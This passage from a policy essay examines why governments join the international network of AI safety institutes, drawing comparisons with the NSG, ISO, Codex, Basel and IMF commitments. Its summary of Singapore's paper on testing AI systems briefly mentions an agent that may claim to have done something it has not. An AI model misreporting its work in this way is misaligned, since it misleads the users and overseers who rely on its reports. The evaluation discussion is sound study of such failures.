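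A seat in the Network probably does not reassure anyone about a government's debts. Members do not examine one another's finances or even AI policies. A company choosing where to build a data centre might take membership as a small sign that a government understands AI, but electricity prices and reliable courts would probably matter more.

### India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

India's campaign to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group looks like a clear case of status-seeking. The group's 48 governments agree on rules for exporting nuclear material and technology. Other countries created it in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, to stop anyone else from following India's example. In 2008 the group exempted India from the rule that buyers must open all their nuclear facilities to international inspectors, which allowed India to buy reactors and uranium abroad. India therefore already had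 much of what it needed when it formally applied for full membership in May 2016.

The recognition surely mattered. India had long objected that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, was discriminatory. In *Ascending Order*, a review of a book by the political scientist Rohan Mukherjee, Ward writes that Cold War India is one of the test cases for Mukherjee's theory, which predicts whether a rising power will cooperate with an institution, challenge it or try to reform it.

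But India had at least three other motives. One was to protect the access it had already won. In 2011 the group tightened its rules on technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, so that buyers normally had to belong to the NPT. India had not signed the treaty and could not block the change because it was not a member of the group. The group decides by consensus, so a seat would have given India a veto over later changes. The second motive was commercial. The government argued that membership would make nuclear trade more predictable, which matters to companies deciding whether to build plants that will run for decades. The third was rivalry with Pakistan, which applied within days of India. If India had entered first, it could have kept Pakistan out.

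Keeping Pakistan out would have protected India's status but also served its security, so even opposing a new member does not prove that a state is seeking status. The group could have tested India's motive more clearly by permanently guaranteeing India's trade without giving it a seat. If India had kept campaigning for one, status would have been the most likely remaining reason.

China objected to admitting a country that had not signed the NPT, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not admit India. The Network's members have no veto over anyone's trade, and there is no public sign that they have ever rejected an applicant. India would therefore have weaker material motives for joining the Network, but a seat probably also carries less prestige.

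### What governments say about AI

Governments rarely admit that they want prestige, and their official statements about joining the Network give mostly technical reasons. The best evidence that they seek status is what they emphasise. The leaders who announced the plan in Seoul described it as a network among "key partners", a flattering term for every signatory. Kenya's state broadcaster stressed that the country was the first and only African member. South Korean governments have repeatedly set the goal of becoming one of the world's top three AI powers.

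Being on the list of signatories can affect how outsiders describe a country. A month after the Seoul summit, Mohanty and Bharadwaj named the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and the EU as signatories "at the forefront of AI development". Neither Singapore nor Japan hosts a developer of frontier models. Both had strong reputations in technology before the summit, so one essay cannot show that signing raised their standing. But a government seeking status would want to be named in such a group.

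Singapore has pursued status less consistently. According to Davis, it easily met most of the OECD's economic conditions but never applied, partly because it did not want to upset its neighbours by setting itself apart from them. A government that did not seek membership of such a prestigious economic club probably did not join the Network for prestige alone. Singapore also took on a large share of the testing, which suggests that it had other motives.

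### Hosting summits

Hosting a summit is a better way to gain status than joining the Network, because a summit has only one or two hosts and its declaration is usually named after the location. South Korea co-hosted the 2024 summit with Britain, and the texts that led to the Network are named after Seoul.

India is not a member of the Network, but it held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and presented it as the first of the series in the Global South. This fits Davis's view that India's standing comes from leading the developing world, which she also uses to explain why India refuses to seek OECD membership. Joining a group of American allies would do little for that role, whereas hosting brought the world's leaders and AI companies to Delhi. Hosting also had practical benefits, since a host can attract investors and has a large say in the theme. India chose "impact" instead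 of "safety". Mohanty and Bharadwaj had also appealed to influence more than prestige when they argued that India needed its own institute, since they wanted the country to remain part of the discussion.

Barbados is a better example of a small state acting as a good power. It agreed to co-host a special summit on AI safety with the United Nations in Bridgetown in late 2026. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, was already well known for her climate diplomacy. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that he expected messages from leaders on every continent and ministers from countries including Norway, which had recently joined Finland in calling for control of frontier AI.

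Discussing the choice of Barbados, Gill said that the countries most exposed to decisions made elsewhere should help shape those decisions. His argument was about influence rather than prestige, though a summit that influenced no one could still raise the country's profile.

The audience for such meetings is growing. Gill said that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, compared with about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. More countries are also hosting the meetings, which makes the role of host slightly less distinctive. Switzerland is due to hold a summit in June 2027.

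### What the status account rules out

The most serious objection to the status account is that it can explain any decision after the fact. If Japan joins the OECD, it wants to be seen with advanced countries, and if India refuses, it wants to be seen leading poorer ones. If Canada joins the Network after its peers, it is avoiding embarrassment, and if Kenya joins before its peers, it is getting ahead of them. The account is only useful if some behaviour would count against it.

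A member that mainly wants status should oppose enlarging the Network, especially to admit its own peers. The Network has had the same ten members since its launch, but this could simply mean that few other governments were ready to join. Germany's planned entry will be a better test. Members that want to learn or share the work should welcome its specialists, while France would have a reason to delay its entry if it mainly wanted status. Kenya's reaction to a Nigerian application would be an even better test. Singapore has supported an international institution under discussion among all UN members, although a country interested only in status should prefer to protect its rare seat in a smaller group. Singapore could still gain some prestige as one of the proposal's leaders.

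States that join for status should also publicise their entry, because membership cannot raise a country's standing if nobody knows about it. Most governments announce what they join, so publicity alone is weak evidence of this motive. Emphasising how few others have done the same is stronger evidence. The European Commission did this when it announced its AI Office's part in the third joint test, but it was boasting about work rather than membership.

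A government seeking status should be willing to join even if it has nothing to contribute. Kenya joined without an institute, and the Centre for Future Generations noted in 2024 that Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy and South Korea had signed up to the plan before announcing substantial details of their own institutes. Signing early required little of them, so they may also have been keeping their options open. The think tank's own explanation for the spread of institutes was that each country wanted to shape AI governance according to its own vision.

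A simple desire for prestige is harder to reconcile with what members did after joining. Few foreign ministers will hear about Kenya's fraud tasks or Korea's temperature experiments. France, Korea and the EU also took on more of the work in the third joint test, which the United States skipped. If they had valued the Network mainly for being seen with the Americans, they would have had less reason to do more without them.

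## Influence on the agenda

According to the influence account, states without frontier developers join because they want a say in what the Network does next. France, South Korea and the EU may have done more of the testing in 2025 for the same reason. For attending to be worthwhile, Canada or Kenya would only need enough influence over something it cares about, such as which topic the members take up or how they word a recommendation, even if it never won an argument with the United States.

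Joining a network gives states without frontier AI developers a way to influence its agenda. Members see drafts early, when the wording is still easy to change. They can also offer to write the first text on a topic that no other member has taken on, and the others usually work by amending that text. Small members can agree on a position before a meeting so that several delegations present it instead of one.

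A hypothetical example shows why timing matters. Suppose better advice on testing in Kiswahili would be worth 10 to Kenya, and attending costs 1. If Kenya's delegate has a 20 percent chance of getting that advice into an early draft, the attempt is worth 2 on average, for a net gain of 1. Commenting from outside on a nearly finished text might cost only 0.1, but if the chance has fallen to 2 percent by then, the attempt is worth 0.2 and the net gain is only 0.1. If the chance fell slowly enough, commenting from outside would bring the larger net gain.

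### Why European companies did well at ISO

The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli examined this kind of influence in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), which covers ISO, its sister organisation for electrical products (the International Electrotechnical Commission, or IEC), and the International Accounting Standards Board. They also surveyed American and European companies about their part in setting the standards.

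European companies had more influence than American ones over international product standards, although the United States had the larger economy and plenty of engineers. Büthe and Mattli explained this by how countries organise standard-setting at home. In Germany or Britain, one national body heads the system and can quickly tell companies about a new proposal and take a single agreed position back to ISO. The United States has several hundred organisations that write standards, many of them in competition, so American companies tended to hear about proposals later and their representatives found it harder to speak for everyone.

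Learning about a proposed standard late is a disadvantage because small groups of experts settle most of it before the members vote. If a company asks for a different design at the end, everyone else would have to redo their work to accommodate it.

The Americans did better in accounting, where the United States has had one dominant body since 1973 and European arrangements were more fragmented. This contrast strengthens the argument, because the size of the American market can't explain why the same country did well in one field and badly in the other. Büthe and Mattli concluded that money and expertise are necessary but not sufficient. A country also needs domestic institutions that fit the international body, so that information arrives in time and its representatives can act on it.

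This evidence comes from rich countries with large companies, so it doesn't show that a well-organised Kenyan institute would have as much influence as a German one. It is still somewhat encouraging for small states, because organising ten specialists well costs a government far less than creating a frontier developer.

### Who leads the Network's work

The United States and Britain have held most of the leading positions in the Network.

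| Work | Who led it |
|---|---|
| First meeting, San Francisco, November 2024 | United States, as host and chair |
| Joint statement on risk assessment, November 2024 | The EU's AI Office, with Britain |
| Three joint tests, 2024–25 | Singapore and Britain in all three, the United States and Japan in one each |
| San Diego meeting, December 2025 | United States, as host |
| Coordination and drafting, 2026 | Britain |
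| Main source for the July 2026 guidance | United States |

The EU's part in the risk statement, which the European Commission announced before the first meeting, shows that other members could lead from the start. Hosting probably matters less than it seems. The members met in San Diego and Seoul because large machine-learning conferences were there, or at least at the same time, so the choice of Seoul in 2026 doesn't show that Korea set the agenda.

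Drafting is a better measure of influence. When the members published their consensus in February 2026, NIST wrote that it reflected much of the American institute's ongoing work, including its draft guidance. NIST also said it wanted practices that "reflect American values" and promised to keep advocating for US interests in the Network. Britain's AI Security Institute then took charge of turning the consensus into detailed guidance.

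The finished document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science draws on work from the United States, Britain and Singapore. It repeatedly refers readers to the American draft for details. Its method for dividing a test into parts comes from a British protocol, and it uses the British institute's term "capability elicitation" instead of NIST's "performance optimisation". It also refers three times to the Starter Kit, a testing guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and recommends Singapore's Moonshot software alongside Britain's Inspect.

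Singapore is therefore the clearest example of a state without a frontier developer that has influenced a joint text. It had a guide and working software ready when the members needed them, which broadly fits Büthe and Mattli's findings.

Other evidence suggests that small members have limited influence. The February consensus included a point about testing in different languages and cultures. Singapore, Japan, Kenya and others had worked on this in the joint tests, and it was the topic on which Kenya had contributed most. The July guidance, which was the first detailed guidance, mentions languages in its introduction but gives no separate advice on how to test in them. This may be because the joint tests in many languages dealt mainly with safeguards, which the guidance leaves out.

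Dropping "safety" from the Network's name was probably the largest change yet to its agenda, and it followed the lead of the Network's two strongest members. There is no public sign that anyone objected.

Members do not always see drafts much earlier than non-members. Anyone could comment on NIST's draft, so a Brazilian or Nigerian official could have sent in suggestions. Members' advantage was that they discussed the subject with the draft's American drafters in San Diego and saw what the group intended to keep.

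### The July 2026 papers

In February the members listed five questions they could not yet answer. By July, several had published their own papers on these questions. The AI Security Institute presented papers from Singapore, Canada and France, and ISED lists a fourth in the same series, by the EU's AI Office.

| Question left open in February | Member that wrote about it |
|---|---|
| Should evaluations start from a theory of how harm could occur? | EU (on which risks to test for) |
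| What should evaluators put first? | France |
| What should they share? | Canada |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None, though Canada discusses it briefly |
| How should they test whole systems? | Singapore |

None of these four members is the United States or Britain, which is good evidence that other members can lead work on a topic, at least when the strongest members have not already settled it. But the series contains no paper from Australia, Japan, Kenya or Korea.

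Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) is about AI systems, the finished products that people use, rather than the models inside them. It explains that a general-purpose model may make up a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may make up a refund policy. An AI agent may also pay the wrong refund, or claim to have done something it has not.

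They advise evaluators to test a system with the same filters, tools and memory its customers use, but to isolate it so that the test can't affect real accounts. Evaluators should check both the result and how the system reached it. The order of an agent's steps matters if it has to follow a fixed procedure, but if it can choose its own route, it makes more sense to check the final result, such as whether it updated the right file.

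The staff also discuss how to set a pass mark, which the joint guidance leaves out. Some failures should be unacceptable whatever the overall score. For the rest, an evaluator can compare the system with its previous version, with a person doing the same job, or with a similar product.

This topic suits a country without a frontier developer. Few governments can examine an unreleased model, but many already use AI systems in public services. At UN meetings in Geneva in 2026, officials repeatedly raised the lack of a dependable way to evaluate the systems in front of them, according to IDinsight's *Governing AI takeaways from the 2026 AI for Good Global Summit* (2026). Singapore's paper addresses that need and also promotes Singapore's own methods, since its procedure is adapted from the Starter Kit.

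The Canadian institute argues that evaluators should disclose as much as they safely can, including why they ran a test, how they scored it, which version of the model they used, whether they have a conflict of interest and how uncertain the result is. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the institute puts the 95 percent confidence interval at about 74 to 89 percent. A second model that scores 87 may therefore be no better.

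Evaluators should withhold some information, such as questions about making weapons and working methods for breaking safeguards. They should also withhold part of each test so that developers can't train their models on it. The paper recommends different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted institutions and the model's developer. It lists the Network's members among the institutions that could securely receive details of successful jailbreaks, and describes them as well suited to keeping private test questions.

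If other governments accepted this proposal, members would receive useful information that outsiders would not. Canada, a member that has had little hands-on access in the joint tests, would benefit. There are sound safety reasons for the distinction, so the proposal need not have been motivated by self-interest. It would also need the agreement of the institutes that hold the information, and Thurnherr had urged the British and American institutes to be cautious about sharing detailed test methods.

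Because time, computing power, access and expertise are limited, the French institute recommends that evaluators first ask which decision a test will inform, who will make it, and what result would change it. It advises them to begin with a light test and continue only if it reveals something worth examining. For example, a health ministry might reject any chatbot that gives dangerous advice in more than 2 percent of cases. If a first test finds dangerous answers to 15 of 50 typical questions, the ministry can reject the chatbot without paying to test 5,000 more.

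France's advice would be most useful to institutes with small budgets, including Kenya's. But the joint guidance completed that same month leaves the question open, so the group had not adopted France's answer. Each of the other papers also represents only its own institute's views and does not commit other members. The papers' influence will be easier to judge when the members publish their next guidance, which they expect to focus on AI agents. Singapore and Korea have already tested agents together and will have results to contribute.

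### Votes and chairs in older bodies

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the food standards body whose sardine rule Peru used against the EU, gives small states a formal vote, which the Network does not. Each of its almost 190 members has one vote. In July 2012, the Commission approved limits for residues of ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, by 69 votes to 67. The United States supported the limits, and the EU and China opposed them. If one country had switched from yes to no, the vote would have been tied and the limits would have failed.

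Codex members seldom vote, however, and most of the work happens in committees. Each committee has a host government, which pays for its meetings and appoints its chair. Of the ten committees on general subjects such as hygiene and labelling, high-income countries host eight and China hosts the other two. Middle-income countries have done better with particular products. India hosts the committee on spices, Malaysia the one on fats and oils, and Mexico the one on fresh fruit and vegetables. In November 2024 the members elected a Kenyan, Allan Azegele, to chair the whole Commission. Codex was over sixty years old by then, so his election is weak evidence of how soon a Kenyan might lead the Network.

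Attendance at Codex meetings was very uneven for a long time. In *Cracking the Codex* (1993), Natalie Avery, Martine Drake and Tim Lang counted 2,578 participants between 1989 and 1991. More than 60 percent came from Europe and North America, and only 7 percent from Africa. About a quarter of all participants represented industry.

The two UN agencies behind Codex, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, responded in 2003 with a trust fund for poorer members. By the end of 2015 it had paid for more than 2,000 people to attend meetings or training. But delegates can do little if nobody at home has studied the drafts or told them what to ask for. A second fund, started in 2016, therefore gives countries multi-year grants to strengthen their national Codex committees, which consult ministries, farmers and companies before meetings. Büthe and Mattli's findings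 suggest the same remedy. A similar fund for the Network would need to pay for evaluators in countries such as Kenya as well as travel to meetings.

The closest comparison in AI is JTC 1/SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence. It has roughly forty participating national bodies, each with one vote, and others that only observe. Under ISO's rules, a draft international standard fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it. If forty bodies vote, a coalition of eleven small countries could block a draft without the United States or China.

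In the subcommittee's early years, three of its five working groups also had convenors from countries without a frontier developer (Canada, Ireland and Japan). The other two convenors came from China and the United States. But a convenor's nationality doesn't show whose interests the work serves. The subcommittee's first chair, Wael William Diab, was a senior director at the Chinese company Huawei, while the American standards body ran the secretariat.

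Standards bodies that give small states a formal vote tend to be slow. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates a globally inclusive body such as SC 42 high on legitimacy but low on expertise and on its ability to keep up with AI. Members typically revise a standard only every five years, and users usually have to pay to read it. The same study rates a group of the Seoul signatories high on expertise and speed but low on legitimacy. A small state can therefore choose between a guaranteed vote in a large, slow body and a larger share of the discussion in a small, fast group.

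States may be able to use the Network to influence ISO standards. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who work with AI standards. They found that few organisations had adopted formal AI standards, partly because company groups and AI safety institutes publish documents that serve much the same purpose. They propose that ISO and similar bodies concentrate on well-established issues and leave newer technical questions to faster partners. If the Network became such a partner, its members would shape the material before SC 42's forty voters saw it. Their influence would be hard to prove, because Roberts and Ziosi found very little public information about who proposes and drafts standards.

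### Core members, associates and observers

The Network has no published voting rules. Before the Network first met, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described it as more a gathering of separate bodies than an organisation, and proposed a clearer structure.

| Tier | Who would belong | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an AI safety institute or equivalent | Vote, lead working groups, use all shared resources | Take part in all activities and help run the Network |
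| Associate | Countries whose work on AI safety is just beginning | Join working groups, use some resources, observe decisions | Contribute to working groups and share information |
| Observer | Other countries, organisations, universities and companies | Join particular projects, use some resources | Give expert advice |

One proposal would let core members keep a country at associate level because of weak cybersecurity or political rivalry. Chinese researchers or institutions might join as associates or observers, and companies only as observers.

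A small secretariat would handle the central work. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably the United States and Britain, would have permanent places, and one to three more places would rotate among the other core members. If all eight remaining members qualified as core and served one-year terms, each would have a turn every eight years with one rotating place, or about every two years and eight months with three.

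Membership tiers would make it easier to admit more countries without slowing down technical work or exposing sensitive information, but they would have disadvantaged Kenya in 2024. Kenya had no AI safety institute, so it would probably have started as an associate without a vote. Under the current informal arrangement, nobody can outvote Kenya, but it has no right to insist on anything. An informal group also tends to follow whoever brings a finished draft, and the United States and Britain have the most staff to write one.

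The Network has not announced any membership tiers. If it adopts them, France, Canada and Korea would have a strong reason to join as core members, because only core members could vote and lead working groups. Associate membership would be useful mainly for the chance to comment on drafts or to qualify for core membership later.

### Lending legitimacy to other countries' rules

Most countries have had no part in the main discussions. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, examined seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration. It found that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, were parties to none of them, and seven were parties to all. The figure of 118 is more informative, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so only G7 countries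 could be parties to all seven.

At the end of the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance that July had never before taken part in a debate on AI, according to Berliner Zeitung. This does not mean that 111 of the 118 excluded countries have caught up, because the advisory body counted parties to particular texts, while Guterres counted participants in a discussion. He must also have meant a narrow kind of debate, since UNESCO's 193 member states had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021.

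Critics of small states' participation say that membership can benefit the countries that write the rules more than the newcomers. In 2022, the researcher Marie-Therese Png described a "paradox of participation", in which institutions include people from the global South without changing the arrangements that harm them. There is some support for this criticism in the Network's case. Adan, Guest and Araujo listed greater legitimacy among the benefits of admitting more countries, yet their proposal would have denied many of those countries a vote. NIST can present American methods as an international consensus partly because Kenya is a member.

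The critics also point to the staff time required. If a government has four AI specialists who together work 180 weeks a year, sending one to two meetings and having that person read the drafts might take six weeks, or about 3 percent of the total. Leading a topic could take half of one person's year, or more than 12 percent of the total. That time would not be available for checking the health ministry's chatbot or writing the terms on which the government buys AI.

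In Bridgetown, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados complained that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. She wanted the right to switch off an AI product to be a condition of buying it, and she thought an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. Barbados could put the first demand into its purchasing contracts without joining the Network, although a seller might refuse such a small customer.

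The usual reply is that staying away would not improve the rules. NIST would have written its draft without Kenya, and the other members would still have used it. A Kenyan boycott would have saved some staff time but removed a team that could point out when a test failed in Kiswahili. The argument is convincing when one small state acts alone. But if all the members without frontier developers threatened to leave, the United States and Britain would risk losing their claim to speak for other countries, so these members could bargain with the legitimacy that critics worry about giving away.

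Participation still takes specialists away from other useful work at home. A government can limit this by contributing only where it knows more than the others. Singapore, Canada and France each wrote about one question in July. Kenya could do the same for testing in African languages. Vukosi Marivate, a South African member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said at the Bridgetown summit that models perform much worse in these languages.

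## Evidence that separates the motives

Telling the motives apart requires finding behaviour that one account predicts and another does not. If Kenya led the Network's work on testing in African languages, for example, supporters of nearly every account could cite it as evidence, because Kenya would be shaping a text, its staff would be learning, and other African governments would notice.

The five accounts agree that states join. They differ on which states should be keenest, when they should join and what should happen afterwards.

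| Account | Who should be keenest | When they should join | What should happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | States that depend on foreign models and have no agreement with a developer | Soon after others, in case latecomers get worse terms | Members obtain information or models that similar outsiders do not |
| Implementation discretion | States that want some other benefit but have not decided how to regulate | While commitments are loose | Domestic rules change little, and members resist firmer wording |
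| Learning | States with some specialists but little experience of testing | Once they have staff to send | Members take on harder tests and welcome skilled newcomers |
| Status | States that would be the first of their peers to join, or the last left out | Early, while a seat is rare | Members publicise the seat, do little routine work and oppose the entry of peers |
| Influence | States with a stake in the wording and something to offer | Before the main drafts are settled | Members propose topics and write texts |

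Some of these predictions separate the motives better than others. Suppose an observer thinks Korea is equally likely to have joined to learn or to gain status. Early entry is about as likely under either motive, so it shouldn't change her mind. But suppose, using invented percentages, that a state that wants to learn has an 80 percent chance of taking on harder tests in its second year, and a state that wants status has a 20 percent chance. If Korea then takes on harder tests, the odds move from even to four to one in favour of learning. Most governments have mixed motives, so the odds are about which motive mattered more.

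### Bank rules in countries that had no say in them

Ten members are too few for much statistical work, but banking offers many more cases. In 2004 the Basel Committee, a group of regulators from the largest financial centres, agreed on a standard called Basel II. The standard's ten components cover how much capital banks must hold against losses, what they must disclose and how officials should supervise them. Basel II is much more complicated than the Committee's first standard, from 1988. *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (Jones, 2020) quotes an estimate that a large bank may need more than 200 million calculations to work out its required capital under Basel II.

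Countries outside the Basel Committee had no influence over Basel II and no duty to adopt it. The IMF and the World Bank gave them mixed advice. Belize reported that the IMF had told it not to adopt the standard, while in francophone West Africa the IMF strongly encouraged adoption. Many small countries with simple banks adopted parts of Basel II anyway.

Jones and Zeitz (2019), in *Financial convergence in the financial periphery*, set out to explain why. They collected data on 100 jurisdictions outside the Committee, mostly from a survey in which regulators described their own rules. By 2015, 71 of the 100 had adopted at least one of the ten components. VoxEU's *Basel standards and developing countries* (2018) puts the number at 90, but includes jurisdictions that were still adopting a component. Jurisdictions in Jones and Zeitz's data had adopted 3.5 components on average, but the number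 varied widely, and Norway, Taiwan, Serbia and Bolivia each reported adopting all ten.

Jones and Zeitz suspected that regulators were following the countries they were connected to, and they tested four kinds of connection.

- Foreign banks at home. A foreign bank avoids reporting under two sets of rules if its host country regulates as its home country does, and the two supervisors can work together more easily.
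- Domestic banks abroad. A country's own banks may find it easier to get a foreign licence if the regulator there recognises the rules they follow at home.
- Networks of supervisors. Officials who meet regularly may learn from one another or copy one another. The researchers recorded membership of twelve networks, most of them regional.
- Competition for capital. Investors compare countries with similar credit ratings, so a government may adopt what its rivals have adopted.

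Which countries a state is connected to matters more than how many connections it has. Madagascar and Colombia each had six foreign-owned banks in 2008. Colombia's came from Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States, which had all made considerable progress with the Basel standards, and Colombia had adopted six components of the standards. Madagascar's came from France, Mauritius and Mali, and it had adopted one component.

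The researchers captured this with a spatial lag model. For each country and each kind of connection, they calculated the average number of components that the connected countries had adopted a year earlier. This average is called the "spatial lag", though the connections need not be geographic. In 2008, for example, Nigerian banks had subsidiaries in Cameroon, Ghana, Rwanda, Uganda and Britain. If those countries had adopted 0, 1, 0, 1 and 8 components (invented figures), Nigeria's spatial lag for domestic banks abroad would be 2.

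The model then estimates whether countries with higher averages adopted more components themselves. In simplified form it is

y = a + b₁L₁ + b₂L₂ + b₃L₃ + b₄L₄ + controls + error

where y is the number of components a country adopted, each L is its average for one kind of connection, and each b is the number of extra components associated with an average one component higher. The controls include the size of the financial sector, corruption, democracy, region and recent agreements with the IMF. The researchers also added an average for trading partners. If general openness to the world economy explained adoption, this average should have mattered too, but it made no clear difference in the main results.

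| Connection | 2008 (96 countries) | 2013 (65 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign banks at home | No clear effect | No clear effect, though close |
| Domestic banks abroad | 0.57 | No clear effect |
| Networks of supervisors | 1.09 | No clear effect |
| Competition for capital | No clear effect | 0.28 |

A one-component difference is larger for some connections than for others, so comparing typical differences between countries is more useful. In 2008, a one-standard-deviation difference in the average for supervisors' networks was associated with about 0.9 extra components, compared with about 0.7 for domestic banks abroad.

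The results changed between the two years partly because the set of non-member countries changed. The Committee expanded in 2009, when countries such as Brazil, China and South Korea joined. Jones and Zeitz think competition for investment mattered more to the smaller economies that remained outside.

Regulators adopted Basel II rules to help their domestic banks abroad or to compete for foreign capital. Both motives resemble the access account, since the regulators wanted their banks or economies to gain something from foreigners. The result for supervisors' networks is harder to interpret because the study couldn't separate two explanations. Officials may have learned from their peers' experience, which fits the learning account, or copied regulators they admired, which is closer to the status account. How well the rules suited a country also mattered, since countries with larger financial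 sectors and more concentrated banking adopted more of Basel II.

The estimates are associations. When the researchers used a different statistical method, the result for supervisors' networks held, but the result for domestic banks abroad did not. They also measured written rules, which a government can adopt without enforcing. In an earlier paper, Jones and Zeitz called implementation outside the Committee "shallow and highly selective" in most countries.

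The study explains why countries outside the Basel Committee adopted its standards, and most of those countries could not have obtained a seat. It therefore can't show why a state would want to help write a standard. It shows that many governments adopt standards they had no part in writing, so wanting to use the Network's guidance would be a poor reason to join it. The finding about supervisors' networks is more relevant to why states join, because regulators who belonged to a group tended to adopt what its other members had adopted. But the study did not examine why they belonged.

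### Pakistan and Ethiopia

A regression can't show what officials were trying to achieve. For the 2020 volume, which covers ten countries and a West African currency union, Jones and her colleagues interviewed more than 200 regulators, bank employees and experts. They found that reducing financial risk was rarely the main reason for adopting the newer standards.

Pakistan had adopted the most, with 14 of 18 components of Basel II and III by January 2019. Naqvi's *Pakistan* found that different groups had pushed for the standards at different times. The IMF and the World Bank made Basel I a condition of their support. Politicians who wanted to export financial services then made it easier to adopt Basel II, and regulators used the new rules to force small banks to merge. The 2007–08 financial crisis largely discredited Basel II in the regulators' eyes, but by then the large private banks had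 already paid to comply with it. These banks also wanted to expand abroad, and successfully lobbied the central bank to continue with the standards.

Ethiopia was the only one of the eleven cases that had adopted no component of the Basel standards by January 2019, according to the Global Economic Governance Programme's *What are Basel standards and why do they matter?*. Its officials knew the standards well from donors and the IMF. But Weis, in *Ethiopia*, explains that the government kept foreign banks out and wanted to direct credit to industry, as several East Asian countries had done. Ethiopian banks benefited from this protection and had little interest in expanding abroad, so none of the groups that had pushed for Basel in Pakistan had much reason to do so in Ethiopia.

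Weis also reported growing pressure for openness and a long-term plan to move slowly towards international standards. In November 2025 the central bank issued rules in line with Basel II and III and raised the minimum capital ratio from 8 to 11 percent, according to Addis Fortune's *NBE Updates Banking Supervision with Basel-Aligned Capital Rules* (2025). allAfrica's *Ethiopia's Banking Sector Transition to Basel II and III* reported that banks will move to the new rules gradually.

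Neither Pakistan nor Ethiopia had a seat on the Basel Committee, so membership can't explain why Pakistan adopted 14 components of its standards and Ethiopia adopted none. Pakistan's reasons also changed over thirty years, even though its policy looked consistent from outside. Similarly, a government could join the Network for one reason and stay for another.

Kenya was also one of the eleven cases. Its central bank, which has close ties to regulators and policy experts abroad, led the adoption of the Basel standards. It took the standard approach of Basel II, left out the parts that rely on banks' own risk models, and wrote liquidity rules simpler than Basel III's but arguably better suited to Kenyan banks, according to VoxEU. Kenya might treat standards for testing AI the same way, adopting what its staff can manage and rewriting the rest.

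### Do commitments change states?

Members of a body may behave differently from outsiders because the states that join would have behaved that way anyway. Political scientists debated this selection problem in relation to an IMF rule.

A state that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement promises not to restrict ordinary international payments. If a company has to pay for imports or interest on a foreign loan, the authorities must let it obtain the foreign currency. IMF members decide whether to accept this obligation, but they can't formally withdraw from it later. The IMF offers no direct reward for accepting it, and governments sometimes want restrictions to save scarce foreign currency.

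In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) argued that governments accept Article VIII to convince traders and investors that their economies will stay open. Breaking a public legal promise damages a government's reputation more than changing an ordinary policy does. She found that governments were more likely to accept the obligation, and to keep it, if others in their region did. She concluded that legal commitments change behaviour.

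The raw figures seem to support Simmons strongly. The data cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, with one observation per country per year. States that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26 percent of observations (350 of 1,354), compared with 76 percent (1,326 of 1,746) for states that had not. After allowing for measurable differences between the two groups, she still estimated that states bound by Article VIII were up to 27 percent less likely to restrict payments.

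Using the same data, von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) examined how states behaved before they made the commitment. Among states that eventually committed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent about four years beforehand, and from then on they were already behaving like states that had accepted the obligation. The IMF had encouraged this sequence by usually urging governments to remove their restrictions before making the commitment.

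Von Stein compared the problem to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. The sick take it and the healthy don't, so doctors comparing the two groups can't tell how much of the difference in health comes from the drug and how much from the disease. Researchers studying Article VIII can adjust for measurable differences such as income, but a government's determination to keep its economy open is hard to measure, and it could lead the government both to accept the obligation and to comply with it. Von Stein built a statistical model to account for such hidden factors and found that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

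The same mistake would be easy to make with the Network. Suppose five of ten governments have already decided to set up testing institutes, and only those five join. Two years later, every member has an institute and no outsider does. Membership would appear to have caused the difference, even though the five members would have set up their institutes anyway.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract willing states and constrain them once they join, so evidence that it attracts willing states is not evidence that it fails to constrain them. They also criticised von Stein's method for relying on strong assumptions about how the hidden factors are distributed.

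Restrictions may also have fallen before acceptance because the IMF generally did not let governments accept Article VIII while they restricted payments. Some governments may have removed restrictions to qualify, as Japan agreed to phase out its shipping limits to enter the OECD. If so, the prospect of joining changed their policies before they joined. A fair comparison would have to begin years before entry and include similar states that never joined.

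### The Network's members and the states outside it

All ten members joined the Network at its launch, so there are no differences in timing to compare. Germany would be the first to join later. Comparing members with outsiders is also difficult, because joining in 2024 required both an invitation from the founders and the country's acceptance. If the founders had invited ten of twenty equally eager governments, members and outsiders would have had the same motives, and comparing them would show only which countries the founders preferred.

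| State | Seat in the Network | Institute | Domestic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Since the launch | None in 2024, one by 2026 | Drafting demanding obligations |
| South Korea | Since the launch | Opened in November 2024 | Passed a framework law in December 2024 |
| Germany | Through the EU, plans its own | Announced in August 2026 | EU AI Act |
| India | None | Announced in January 2025 | Chose guidelines over a new AI law in 2025 |
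| Brazil | None | Unclear | Senate passed a bill in December 2024 |

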